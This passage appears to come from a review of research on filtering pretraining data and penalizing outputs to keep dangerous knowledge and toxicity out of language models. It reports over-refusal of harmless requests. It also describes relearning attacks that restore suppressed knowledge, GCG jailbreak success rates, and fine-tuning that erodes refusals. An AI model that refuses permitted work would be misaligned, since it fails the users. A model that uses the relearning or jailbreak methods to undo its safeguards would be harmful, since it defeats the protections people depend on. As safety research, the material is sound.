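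The mathematics of penalizing gives another reason. In the formula given earlier for the best policy under a penalty, each response has its old probability multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward and cost. Take two answers to a dangerous question, one correct and one wrong, and suppose that they get the same reward and the same cost. The factor is then the same for both, so

$$\frac{\pi(\text{correct})}{\pi(\text{wrong})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{wrong})},$$

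where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before the penalty. Suppose it gave the correct answer 60% of the time, the wrong one 20% of the time, and refused otherwise. A penalty that makes both answers a thousand times less likely relative to refusing leaves probabilities of 0.3%, 0.1% and 99.6%. The model now almost always refuses, but it still prefers the correct answer three to one. Anything that undoes the shift towards refusing brings the knowledge back with it. A filtered model has no such preference to recover, or a much weaker one.

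The formula describes an ideal policy and doesn't show what happens inside a network. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested that more directly in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second one, the "oracle", on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's predictions on text in both languages until the two models' predictions were almost indistinguishable, so the bilingual model appeared from its outputs to have lost its Korean.

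When the researchers trained both models on Korean, the one that used to know it learned much faster. Similarly, a model that had learned multiplication and division, and then copied one that knew only addition and subtraction, relearned the lost skills much faster. Two models can therefore behave the same way, even on the forbidden subject, and still differ in how quickly they can learn it.

A model's apparent ignorance is a poor guide to how well it resists tampering, as Glarou and Jaggi also found in their medical experiments. They compared two half-billion-parameter models, both trained on filtered data. They suppressed one model's medical knowledge after pretraining and penalized the other's throughout pretraining. The first model did worse on medical questions, but it needed only 160,000 tokens of medical articles to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model, while the second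 needed 1.58 million. In another comparison, changing how the training algorithm kept its running statistics made the penalty look far more effective, but nearly all of the extra ignorance disappeared in the first few steps of further training.

### Distillation into a new network

If the old weights retain the unwanted knowledge, a developer can start with new ones. In *distillation*, a student model learns to predict a teacher model's outputs. In the Korean experiment, Lee and colleagues included a student with random initial weights, trained to match the same oracle. It relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did.

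A developer who already had an oracle wouldn't need to copy it, so the researchers next used teachers whose forbidden knowledge they had suppressed by three ordinary methods. Students distilled from these teachers were far more resistant than the teachers themselves, and in some cases almost as resistant as a model trained on filtered data. This is probably because a student learns only from the teacher's outputs, which contain very little of the forbidden knowledge when it has been suppressed well.

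The suppression has to be good. In the arithmetic experiment, one method left the teacher with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division. Another left it with 80% and 1.3%, and that teacher's student turned out better.

Distillation uses both routes. A penalty first changes the teacher's behaviour, and a fresh network then clones that behaviour. The developer needs to label very little data, less than 0.01% of the pretraining data in the language experiment, whereas filtering requires classifying all of it. The disadvantage is that the developer must train another model, although many developers already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run.

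Lee and colleagues also found a way to pay only part of that cost. Their method, UNDO, damages the suppressed model instead of discarding it, then repairs it by distillation. With $\theta$ for the suppressed model's weights and $N$ for random ones, the damaged weights are

$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N.$$

$\alpha$ controls how much of the old network survives, and $\beta$ controls the strength of the noise. With $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ the network is entirely new. More damage made the model more resistant but took longer to repair. At its strongest, UNDO matched filtering while using 60 to 80% of the compute.

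These results come from small models and artificial tasks. UNDO made the knowledge tested by the WMDP questions harder to relearn in a two-billion-parameter model from Google, but it lowered the model's MMLU score by about 5%. Some other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues blame the short repair, which used 0.015% as much data as the original training. The attacks were also much shorter than those in *Deep Ignorance*, with at most 500 steps in the artificial tasks.

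### Does filtering work only for knowledge?

O'Brien and colleagues' results seemed to conflict with previous research. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* and an earlier study of safety during pretraining had both found that removing toxic or harmful text sometimes left models easier to attack, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from the second study and found that the filtered versions were not consistently harder to corrupt by further training.

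To reconcile the findings, they hypothesized that filtering can build lasting protection against *knowledge* that is precise and comes from a small part of the training text, but not against *propensities* such as toxicity or a readiness to comply with harmful requests, because a model needs no precise knowledge to show them. Seeing bad examples of these propensities may even help a model learn what to avoid.

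The experiment by Tice and colleagues on stories about AI comes close to directly testing whether filtering works as well on tendencies as on knowledge. Their unfiltered model was built on the one from *Deep Ignorance*, and their filter removed a similar share of the same pretraining collection. Filtering reduced bad choices, but more than half of the improvement disappeared after post-training with an instruction to behave well. By contrast, the effect of the biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* fully survived further training on harmless data.

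Adding text also seems to affect behaviour and knowledge differently. Adding stories about well-behaved AI reduced bad choices much more than filtering did. O'Brien and colleagues tried a comparable method for knowledge by mixing in documents with false biology, but found no convincing benefit beyond that of filtering. Continued training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores instead of lowering them. They suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better, and that the documents, written one by one, didn't give the models a coherent false belief.

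The hypothesis is partly right about knowledge. Two studies from 2026 confirm that filtering prevents learning and works better in larger models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on removed subjects widened steadily from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, while the gap on other subjects stayed small.

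Maiwald and colleagues found the same pattern in models that predict protein sequences instead of words. They removed viral proteins from the training data and tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins and 99% as much on other proteins. But most of the loss was on a single family of viruses.

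There is less support for the claim that the protection lasts. Further training on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance in every model. Even for the largest model, this cost only $47 to $79 in computing. The proteins came from a public database, so an attacker could get them too. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model with a billion parameters recovered even faster, after training on only 100,000 tokens of medical articles.

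These filters failed much sooner than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, which withstood 305 million tokens, probably in part because the studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi tested how well a model predicts medical articles, which depends a lot on vocabulary and style that a model can pick up quickly. The exam questions in *Deep Ignorance* usually require a particular fact. Glarou and Jaggi's models were also smaller and had much less training. If this explanation is right, filtering protects best when the danger lies in many separate facts that are hard to collect, and poorly when a modest, easily available dataset can teach the whole skill.

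### What developers say about their own filters

Developers have disclosed little about how they filter pretraining data. In 2025 OpenAI released an open-weight model with a model card, a document describing how a model was trained and tested. According to the card, as quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. The company has also hinted at some filtering for GPT-4o.

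O'Brien and colleagues list similar mentions by other companies, including Google, Meta and Anthropic. None of these documents gives precise details of what the developer removed, how much, or how anyone checked that the filter worked. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies keep quiet about pretraining because of competition and the risk of copyright claims. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that most leading developers now do some basic safety filtering. Anthropic has published its own experiment, covered in a later section on costs.

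Developers of biological models have been more specific about what they filter out. Maiwald and colleagues note that Evo 2, a model of genomes, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. The open version of ESM3, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins.

The most prominent recent case is Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about three trillion parameters that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in October 2026 and whose weights it planned to publish. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it did so by cutting data about hacking.

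The effect of removing the hacking data depends heavily on when Moonshot AI removed it. *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of the earlier Kimi K3, which suggests that the company removed the data from post-training. If so, anything K3 learned about hacking in pretraining could still be in the weights. The new model would have had less training on hacking, but it wouldn't be ignorant in O'Brien and colleagues' sense.

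The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences available to open-weight developers, but advises them to combine it with other protections. It adds that researchers don't yet know which training text produces which abilities. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) likewise treats the choice of training data as an unsolved problem.

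### Giving the knowledge back to vetted users

Much dangerous knowledge is also useful. The virology that might help someone design a pathogen also helps researchers develop vaccines, and filtering it out of the training data withholds it from both. A developer could train one model with this knowledge for vetted laboratories and another without it for everyone else, but training a leading model twice would be extremely expensive.

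The main weakness of filtering is that a filtered model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this can also be useful, because a company that runs the model on its own servers could connect it to a database of sensitive research for trusted users only. The company could also train a copy of the filtered model further on the removed subject. This costs less than two complete training runs, but the company still has to run separate models, some of which may have few users.

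Roland and colleagues propose building the separation into a single model. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for every sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, the virology modules always learn from the text, but the shared part of the network learns from it only some of the time. After training, the developer can switch the modules on for a vetted laboratory and delete them for everyone else. With modules for four subjects, one training run yields 16 combinations of enabled subjects.

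Roland and colleagues tested an 800-million-parameter model with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject about as well as filtering the training data would have, with little effect on general text. When trained further on about half a million tokens, the model resisted recovering that knowledge roughly as well as a filtered model did, and much better than a model whose knowledge had only been suppressed. This was a mild attack, and they expect that more data or computing would recover some of the knowledge, as with filtering.

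Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes the same research, says that the company hasn't used GRAM in any production Claude model and may never do so. The tests measured how well the models predict text, not whether they can do dangerous work. Some sensitive abilities may also depend so heavily on general knowledge that no method can separate the two cleanly. For example, deleting a virology module still leaves the chemistry and cell biology that a capable model could reason from.

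## Whether a model can recognize harm it never saw

A common objection to filtering is that a model trained without harmful text won't recognize harm when a user brings it. The same worry arises in driving, where a policy that has never seen a car drift off course can't learn to steer back. For language models, the argument has four steps:

1. To refuse a harmful request, a model has to represent what makes it harmful. Something in its internal activity must distinguish harmful text from harmless text.
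2. A model can learn this distinction only from examples of harm.
3. Filtering removes those examples.
4. A model trained on filtered text will therefore refuse harmful requests less reliably than one trained on everything.

In experiments, models that saw little toxic text are somewhat worse at spotting it, and models trained only on safe text may lose their refusal behaviour more easily. But a model can also learn about harm from text that developers have rewritten, labelled or masked, and this often works better than ordinary training on the original. When developers filter out a whole subject, such as medicine, the filtered model can learn to refuse better than an unfiltered one.

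### How much understanding a refusal needs

Many refusals consist of an apology and a statement that the model can't help. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) tested how closely a model has to attend to a request to learn such a response. The training data paired harmful requests with one of three kinds of answer: a fixed refusal, a fixed sentence about something else, or a safe response written for that request. Within about 100 training steps, the model reproduced the fixed refusal almost perfectly, even for harmful requests it hadn't seen in training. It learned the irrelevant sentence just as quickly. The paper concludes that this kind of refusal depends on little more than a coarse signal that a request is harmful.

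However, a model that gave everyone the same refusal would also get a perfect score on this test. A useful assistant has to answer harmless requests, so it still needs the coarse signal.

A model can recognize an openly malicious request from a very coarse signal, such as the word "bomb" in a question about how to build one. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) points out that refusal training teaches a model when to refuse rather than what makes an answer unsafe, so it can fail when users hide their intentions in an innocent-looking question. The paper instead trains the model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its answers within a safety policy. Compared with refusal training, this made answers safer when a question had both harmless and harmful uses, and about as safe when the request was openly malicious.

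Judging whether an answer is harmful takes more understanding than spotting an alarming word. For example, a list of cleaning products that people should never mix is a useful warning, but adding quantities and a method turns it into harmful instructions. The argument that a model needs exposure to harmful text to recognize harm is therefore most plausible when the harm is disguised or ambiguous.

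### What toxicity filters did in 2023

The first large body of evidence came from Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different selections of text. For the toxicity experiments, they scored every document from 0 to 1 with Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, and removed documents that scored above a cutoff. One "inverse" filter removed the least toxic documents.

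They then measured how often each model wrote toxic text and how well it recognized toxic text written by others. The table shows the results for C4, a large collection of web pages, as percentage changes from the unfiltered model.

| Filter | Text kept | Recognizing toxicity | Writing toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse | 92.2% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| Cutoff 0.9 | 94.9% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Cutoff 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
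| Cutoff 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2% | −52.1% |

Filtering made models worse at recognizing toxicity, but it reduced their toxic writing much more. With the strictest filter, most of the loss in recognition came from two test sets of adversarial examples, meant to be hard for classifiers, where scores fell from 89.0 to 82.1 and from 84.2 to 75.6. Scores on the other two sets fell by less than 2 points. This fits the idea that seeing harmful text in training matters most when the harm is hard to spot.

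Having less text probably doesn't explain why the filtered models did worse. When a separate filter for text quality kept only 45.6% of C4, recognition improved by 1.8%. The model trained on that text also wrote more toxic text, so the quality filter may have kept plenty of toxic material. In a second collection, books scored high on both quality and toxicity.

Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned every model on labelled examples of toxic text before testing how well it recognized toxicity. The table therefore shows the gaps that remained after the filtered models had seen some toxic text. On the easier tests, these gaps were small.

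The researchers concluded that developers should prioritize recognition during pretraining and rely on later methods to reduce toxic output. They didn't test those later methods, or whether the filtered models were worse at refusing harmful requests.

### Adding 4chan to clean text

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* tested the other half of that advice, by asking whether toxic output is easier to remove from a model that has seen more toxic text. The reasoning starts from how networks store concepts. A network often represents a concept as a direction in the space of its internal activity, but it usually has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, with length 1, the paper defines the concept's *entanglement* as its largest overlap with any other:

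$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \ne i} |v_i \cdot v_j|.$$

A value of 0 means that the concept has a direction of its own, and a value of 1 means that it shares one completely. With $N$ concepts in $M$ dimensions, the most entangled concept must have a value of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}.$$

The researchers trained a tiny network with 12 concepts and 4 dimensions, for which the lowest possible entanglement is 0.43. The common concepts had an entanglement of about 0.8. Concepts that were rare in the training data were more entangled, but their entanglement fell toward 0.8 as their share of the data grew.

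If language models work the same way, a model that has seen little toxic text may store toxicity in nearly the same direction as something harmless, such as slang. Suppressing one would then suppress the other. Training on a larger amount of toxic text should separate them and make toxicity easier to remove.

To test this, the researchers trained one-billion-parameter models on C4 and added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of offensive content. They kept the clean text at about 20 billion tokens and varied 4chan's share of the training data from 0 to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points. They trained each version twice.

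The models became steadily better at saying whether a text was toxic as the share of 4chan text in their training data increased. The researchers also used *linear probes*, simple classifiers that try to read a distinction from a network's internal activity. They probed each attention head, a small component that passes information between tokens. With 25% 4chan text, the probes were only about one percentage point more accurate on average than with none, but the model also had more heads that were especially good at identifying toxicity.

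Before post-training, the models trained on more 4chan text wrote more toxic text. The model trained on 10% 4chan data had a toxicity score of 49.50 out of 100 on prompts from the Toxigen dataset, compared with 41.40 for the clean model. Post-training reversed the order. The table shows the Toxigen scores after supervised fine-tuning and after preference training.

| Share of 4chan text | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training |
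|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27 | 38.86 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 33.91 |
| 10% | 37.62 | 27.45 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 26.88 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 29.34 |

Preference training hardly helped the model trained on clean data, but it worked much better on models trained partly on 4chan data. The benefit peaked at around 15% 4chan data and was smaller at 20%, though the 20% model still did better than the clean one. On a second set of prompts, the score after preference training fell from 29.67 with clean data to 13.02 with 10% 4chan data.

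Supervised fine-tuning gained less than 2 points from the toxic data, possibly because it shows the model only good responses, whereas preference training contrasts good and bad ones. A model that already represents the difference between them can make more use of that contrast.

The effect was even larger with *steering*, which shifts a model's internal activity away from the toxic direction while it generates text. Weak steering gave a Toxigen score of 36.30 for the clean model and 16.25 for the model trained with 10% 4chan data, and both predicted ordinary text almost equally well. Strong steering lowered the scores to 19.82 and 2.63 but made both models worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the one trained with 4chan data.

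These results are good evidence about toxic language, but the evidence about harmful requests is much weaker. The researchers attacked the models with GCG, an automated method that searches for text to add to a request so that the model complies. Without steering, GCG succeeded on 80% of 200 requests against the clean model and 82% against the model trained on 10% 4chan data. With strong steering, the rates were 46% and 38.5%, a difference of only 15 requests, which could be due to chance.

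### Rewriting the harmful text instead of deleting it

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested compliance with harmful requests more directly. They scored web text for safety from 0 (safest) to 5. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on the raw text, on only the text that scored 0, or on that safe text plus several kinds of new material that language models generated from the rest.

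A language model rewrote text scored 1 to 3 to include an explanation of why it was harmful or sensitive. In one example, a web page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child and talks about racism. Text scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. The researchers also turned these dialogues into "moral education" articles, which explain what is wrong with the behaviour.

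All the models then went through the same post-training, which included refusals of harmful requests. Finally, the researchers trained them on school mathematics problems, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. The table shows the attack success rate after this step. Each row from the third onwards adds to the setup in the row above.

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
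|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% |
| Plus tags and guided decoding | about 8% |

The model trained only on the safest text complied with more harmful requests, and this increase from 38.8% to 43.8% is the most direct support for the exposure argument. Maini and colleagues attribute it to the lack of unsafe patterns in the model's training data. But the increase is only 5 percentage points, much smaller than the gains from adding text.

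It also appeared after the mathematics training. Immediately after post-training, both the ordinary model and the one with the full set of safety measures had attack success rates close to zero. Brief refusal training was therefore enough to make an ordinary model refuse, but those refusals didn't last. The table is better evidence about how well refusals last than about whether a filtered model can learn them.

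The rewritten text did better than the raw text it came from, so a model can benefit from knowing about abuse without reading it in its original form. Replacing the original with an account of what was wrong with it gave an attack success rate about 10 points lower than filtering alone. The next two rows are weaker evidence about exposure, because the refusals and moral lessons also show the model how to behave.

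In the last row, the researchers returned some harmful text to the training data with a special tag inserted at random positions, amounting to 5% of the text's length. When the finished model writes, a program keeps several possible continuations at each step, discards the half after which the model gives the tag the highest probability, and chooses the most probable of the rest. The tag's probability thus acts as a detector of harm, which the model could learn only from labelled examples.

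When the researchers added tags only in post-training, the attack success rate after the mathematics training was about 30%, nearly four times as high as when they used tags throughout pretraining. So a model can learn about harm late in training, but it may lose that knowledge more easily than if it had learned it earlier.

### When to introduce harmful subjects

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used the same kinds of text to study timing within pretraining. Each model had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. The rewritten text, refusals and, in some versions, tagged harmful text were introduced at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Until then, the model trained only on safe text.

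Before post-training, the model that had seen only safe text was the least safe of the four. With ordinary decoding, the models that began the second phase after 20% or 60% of training were the safest. After post-training and fine-tuning on mathematics, starting the second phase around 20% of the way through training worked best. With the guided decoding described above, starting it at the beginning of training was better.

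Sam and colleagues also used probes to measure how easily they could separate safe and harmful text inside each model. Starting earlier made the separation clearer, particularly when the data included tags. But the models with the clearest separation weren't the safest with ordinary decoding. This is a problem for the exposure argument, which depends on better recognition leading to better refusals. In this experiment, recognition helped most when the decoding method used it explicitly.

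Even with guided decoding, starting early wasn't always best. When the researchers attacked the models with GCG, it worked much better for those that had begun the second phase after 20% or 60% of training. The researchers suggest that early safety training might teach shallow rules before a model has a good grasp of language, but they didn't test this explanation.

The comparison with the safe-only model is also hard to interpret, because that model's pretraining lacked both descriptions of harm and examples of refusal, and either gap could explain its poor results. Similarly, models that started on safety text earlier saw more of it in total. The researchers point out that more safety text didn't consistently make a model safer, so quantity can't explain all the differences.

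### Reading harmful text without learning to write it

Wang and colleagues found that a model doesn't have to learn to produce harmful text to benefit from exposure to it. After masking or penalizing the toxic sentences in Reddit posts, as described earlier, they trained probes on each model's internal activity to tell toxic comments from harmless ones.

The model that had seen no Reddit posts wrote the least toxic text but was the worst at recognizing toxicity. Ordinary training on all the Reddit sentences improved recognition but made the model write much more toxic text. Adding only the harmless sentences didn't improve recognition, so the improvement came from the toxic sentences and not from familiarity with the forum. Masking and penalizing both gave better recognition than ordinary training, with far less toxic output.

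A model can learn about abuse without being trained to predict it. Suppose someone on a forum insults another user, and a third person replies, "There's no need for that." To predict this reply, the model has to recognize that the previous post was an insult. The training signal from the harmless reply reaches the part of the network that processes the insult.

Recognition improved further as the amount of toxic text increased from 20 million to 320 million tokens. The masked model's toxic output rose much less than the ordinarily trained model's. Instruction tuning, which trains a model further on requests and good responses, improved recognition in every model, but the masked and penalized models still had the best combination of recognition and low toxicity.

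This weakens the exposure argument as a case against filtering in general. The argument is still a reason not to delete harmful text altogether, but a developer can filter that text out of what the model learns to write. The main limitation is that Wang and colleagues changed only the end of a small model's training. They also didn't test whether better recognition helped the model resist attacks, a question they leave for training from scratch.

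### Refusing a subject that is missing from training

Toxicity is an awkward test of whether a model can recognize something it has never seen, because no filter removes every insult. Medicine is a cleaner test. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* removed medical text from pretraining, as Glarou and Jaggi did, and compared three ways of doing so: deleting whole documents, masking medical tokens, and replacing those tokens with a meaningless placeholder. The largest filtered models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

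Probes could still distinguish medical tokens from other tokens in the filtered models. The small filtered models did worse on this than unfiltered ones, but *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that the gap closed as the models grew.

The researchers then trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. On new questions, the model trained with placeholders refused medical requests about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse ordinary requests noticeably more often. The model with masked tokens refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

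The researchers suggest that ignorance makes refusing easier because the model only has to separate words it has trained on from words it hasn't. The name of a rare disease looks unfamiliar to a model that has never learned medicine, and that is enough for the model to refuse. This doesn't work for toxicity, because an insult can consist entirely of ordinary words. A model without toxic training text would know the words but not what they mean as an insult.

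The same explanation predicts that a filtered model will be bad at distinctions within the missing subject, and in the probes the filtered models did have trouble telling neurology text from infectious disease text. A developer who removed all of virology could therefore teach a model to refuse questions about viruses in general, but would struggle to make it answer questions about vaccines while refusing questions about weapons.

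This result supports part of the hypothesis that filtering suits precise knowledge better than propensities such as toxicity. But the refusal training included medical questions, so the model had some exposure before its test. Most developers would provide at least that much, since they can describe a forbidden subject in post-training without teaching it. An unforeseen kind of harm, which appears in neither pretraining nor post-training, would be a harder test, but none of these experiments includes one.

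### Imperfect filters and larger models

Maini and colleagues note that toxic content remains even in web collections that developers have already filtered. Suppose that 3% of a ten-trillion-token collection is toxic and a filter catches 79% of it, the share GPT-4 Omni caught in a test by Mendu and colleagues. About 60 billion toxic tokens would remain, compared with only about two billion in the training data of the model with 10% 4chan text.

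But the leftover text would make up just 0.6% of the collection. The experiments with 4chan increased the share and the amount of toxic text together, so they don't show which one matters. If the amount matters, a large model may learn to recognize toxicity from what its filter misses, but if the share matters, a larger collection won't help.

Some current filters aim to remove only a few kinds of harm. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal information, among other things, before pretraining a language model called Beam. The developers left filters for more specific harms to future work. To teach safety, they trained a separate version of the model on their principles and then combined it with a more capable version through distillation. The model can therefore learn about many kinds of harm in pretraining and learn how to respond to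 them afterwards.

The biggest uncertainty is whether these results hold for larger models. The experiments above used models with at most 1.8 billion parameters, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has about three trillion. Two studies described earlier used somewhat larger models, and their results were mixed. Tice and colleagues found that removing stories about AI from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models reduced bad choices, contrary to what the exposure argument predicts. After post-training, however, the filtered model did worse than one trained on extra stories about badly behaved AI.

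Minder and colleagues found that training a three-billion-parameter model on harmful documents with critical comments made it better at resisting jailbreaks than filtering did. In their moral dilemmas, the benefit of the comments grew with scale. In the medical experiment, by contrast, the filtered models were worse at recognizing the subject removed from their training data, but the gap shrank as the models grew.

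## What each route costs in capability

Filtering and penalizing can both remove useful abilities along with dangerous ones. For example, a developer who wants a model that can't help anyone make a biological weapon might filter out papers on dangerous viruses. This also removes facts that a doctor might need, leaves less text to train on, and can weaken the model's knowledge of ordinary biology, which the same papers teach. Penalizing harmful answers instead may leave all that knowledge in place but make the model refuse to tell a student how vaccines work.

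The two routes can limit a model in four separate ways: it may lose facts, lose neighbouring skills, have less data to learn from, or become too cautious. In recent experiments, filters aimed at a narrow subject lowered scores on general tests only slightly, and mostly in neighbouring subjects. Broad toxicity filters have reduced performance more, especially on text by and about minority groups. Safety-trained models vary greatly in how many harmless requests they refuse, and some refuse very few without becoming easy to misuse.

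### Filtering out text about weapons

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data, then trained models from scratch (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). A small language model, fine-tuned on examples of harmful and harmless text, scored every document, and the researchers deleted those above a cutoff. They trained an unfiltered model alongside each filtered one for comparison.

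On multiple-choice questions about harmful subjects, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so only the part above 25% reflects knowledge, and the relative reduction is

$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{2.9}{8.7} \approx 33\%.$$

The filtered model therefore kept two thirds of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Each accuracy has a margin of error of 0.4 points, so the true reduction in that lead could be as low as 25% or as high as 41% if the two errors went in opposite directions. The unfiltered model was only 8.7 points better than guessing, so it had little harmful knowledge to lose.

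At this cutoff, the researchers found no significant drop in general knowledge, prose, code, or ordinary chemistry and biology. Mathematics results were noisy, with gains at some cutoffs and losses at others. When the filter was too strict, scores fell mainly in chemistry and biology, the harmless subjects closest to the removed text. O'Brien and colleagues likewise found general scores almost unchanged in *Deep Ignorance*, where the filter removed much more of the harmful knowledge.

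Adding a more capable classifier did not help. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slightly better than the small model at recognizing harmful text in test documents written by language models. But when Chen and colleagues combined the two in a two-step filter, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the harmful questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the synthetic test documents.

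The researchers designed the experiment to exclude one of the four capability losses, the one caused by having less training data. They drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of examples. The results therefore show what happens when a developer can replace the deleted text. A developer without spare text could lose more capability.

### Removing single tokens

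Deleting a whole document also deletes its harmless parts. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* measured this loss for a filter meant to remove medical text. A document classifier flagged 18% of a large web collection as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Only about 23% of all documents contained no medical tokens. A document filter must therefore either discard a lot of harmless text or let a lot of medical text through.

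To filter single tokens, the researchers first needed examples of medical tokens. They used a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, each responding to a particular theme, and selected 600 medical features. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered a phrase such as "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

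The researchers used these labels to train a much smaller classifier, which could process the whole collection with little compute. It uses the text on both sides of a token, because "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. The researchers then masked the flagged tokens or replaced them with placeholders.

The researchers compared token and document filters that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, using models with 521 million parameters. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering did less damage to the models' predictions of biology papers. In a later test with 1.8 billion parameters, the token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered one on two of three medical exams and about the same on other subjects. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores but did not visibly affect scores in other sciences or the humanities.

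Both kinds of filter became more effective as the models grew. The researchers expressed this as a compute slowdown:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{\text{compute used to train the filtered model}}{\text{compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well}}.$$

For the largest models, document filtering caused about a 30-fold slowdown, and replacing medical tokens with placeholders caused a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold. An unfiltered model could match the placeholder model's predictions of medical text with less than 1/7,000 of the compute.

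The second figure makes the difference in prediction quality sound larger than it is, because prediction error falls slowly as compute grows. If each doubling of compute reduced the error by 3.4%, for example, a 7,000-fold slowdown would correspond to an error about 56% higher. The near-chance scores on two medical exams, mentioned earlier, are easier to interpret.

A model that lacks the facts about a subject may still answer questions on it confidently. When the researchers asked how adults usually get botulism, a rare form of food poisoning, a model trained with masked medical tokens answered bullying, peer pressure and social media. An unfiltered model of the same size correctly answered contaminated food. A developer who removes a subject from the training data therefore also has to teach the model to decline questions about it, or users will get nonsense.

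### Having less text to train on

The loss of capability from a very strict filter is clearest in an older DeepMind study. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) filtered a web collection for toxicity at three cutoffs, which kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. With the strictest filter, a 1.4-billion-parameter model predicted web text only about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size, and its accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Human raters, however, noticed little difference in how grammatical or comprehensible the models' writing was.

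Much of the increase in prediction error seems to have come from losing certain kinds of text rather than from having less text overall. Error rose by 7% on the least toxic documents and by 34% on the most toxic ones. If the smaller dataset had contained too few examples, the model would be expected to memorize it, but the researchers saw no sign of this.

Losing data to filtering matters more when the deleted examples cannot be replaced. *Toxicity of the Commons* deals with public-domain books and newspapers, which are much scarcer than web pages. To lose as little text as possible, it keeps mildly toxic passages with a content warning and has the worst ones rewritten. Examples deleted from a fixed driving log are also hard to replace, although lost data was probably not the main reason for BC-Safe's lower reward in the robot benchmarks.

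### Text by and about minority groups

Welbl and colleagues also found that toxicity filtering worsened predictions more for some groups than for others. The unfiltered model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered models did worse on text about women. Of the ethnic groups tested, the unfiltered model was best at predicting text about Hispanic Americans, but filtering worsened those predictions the most. Filtering also worsened predictions more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in the English associated with white Americans.

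This damage also occurs without filtering. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) compared further training on non-toxic text, a form of filtering, with methods that steer the output using a toxicity model, which resembles applying a penalty while the model writes. One steering method multiplied perplexity, a measure of how hard text is to predict, by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Another, at its strongest setting, raised the ratio of perplexity on African-American English to perplexity on white-aligned English from about 3 to almost 400.

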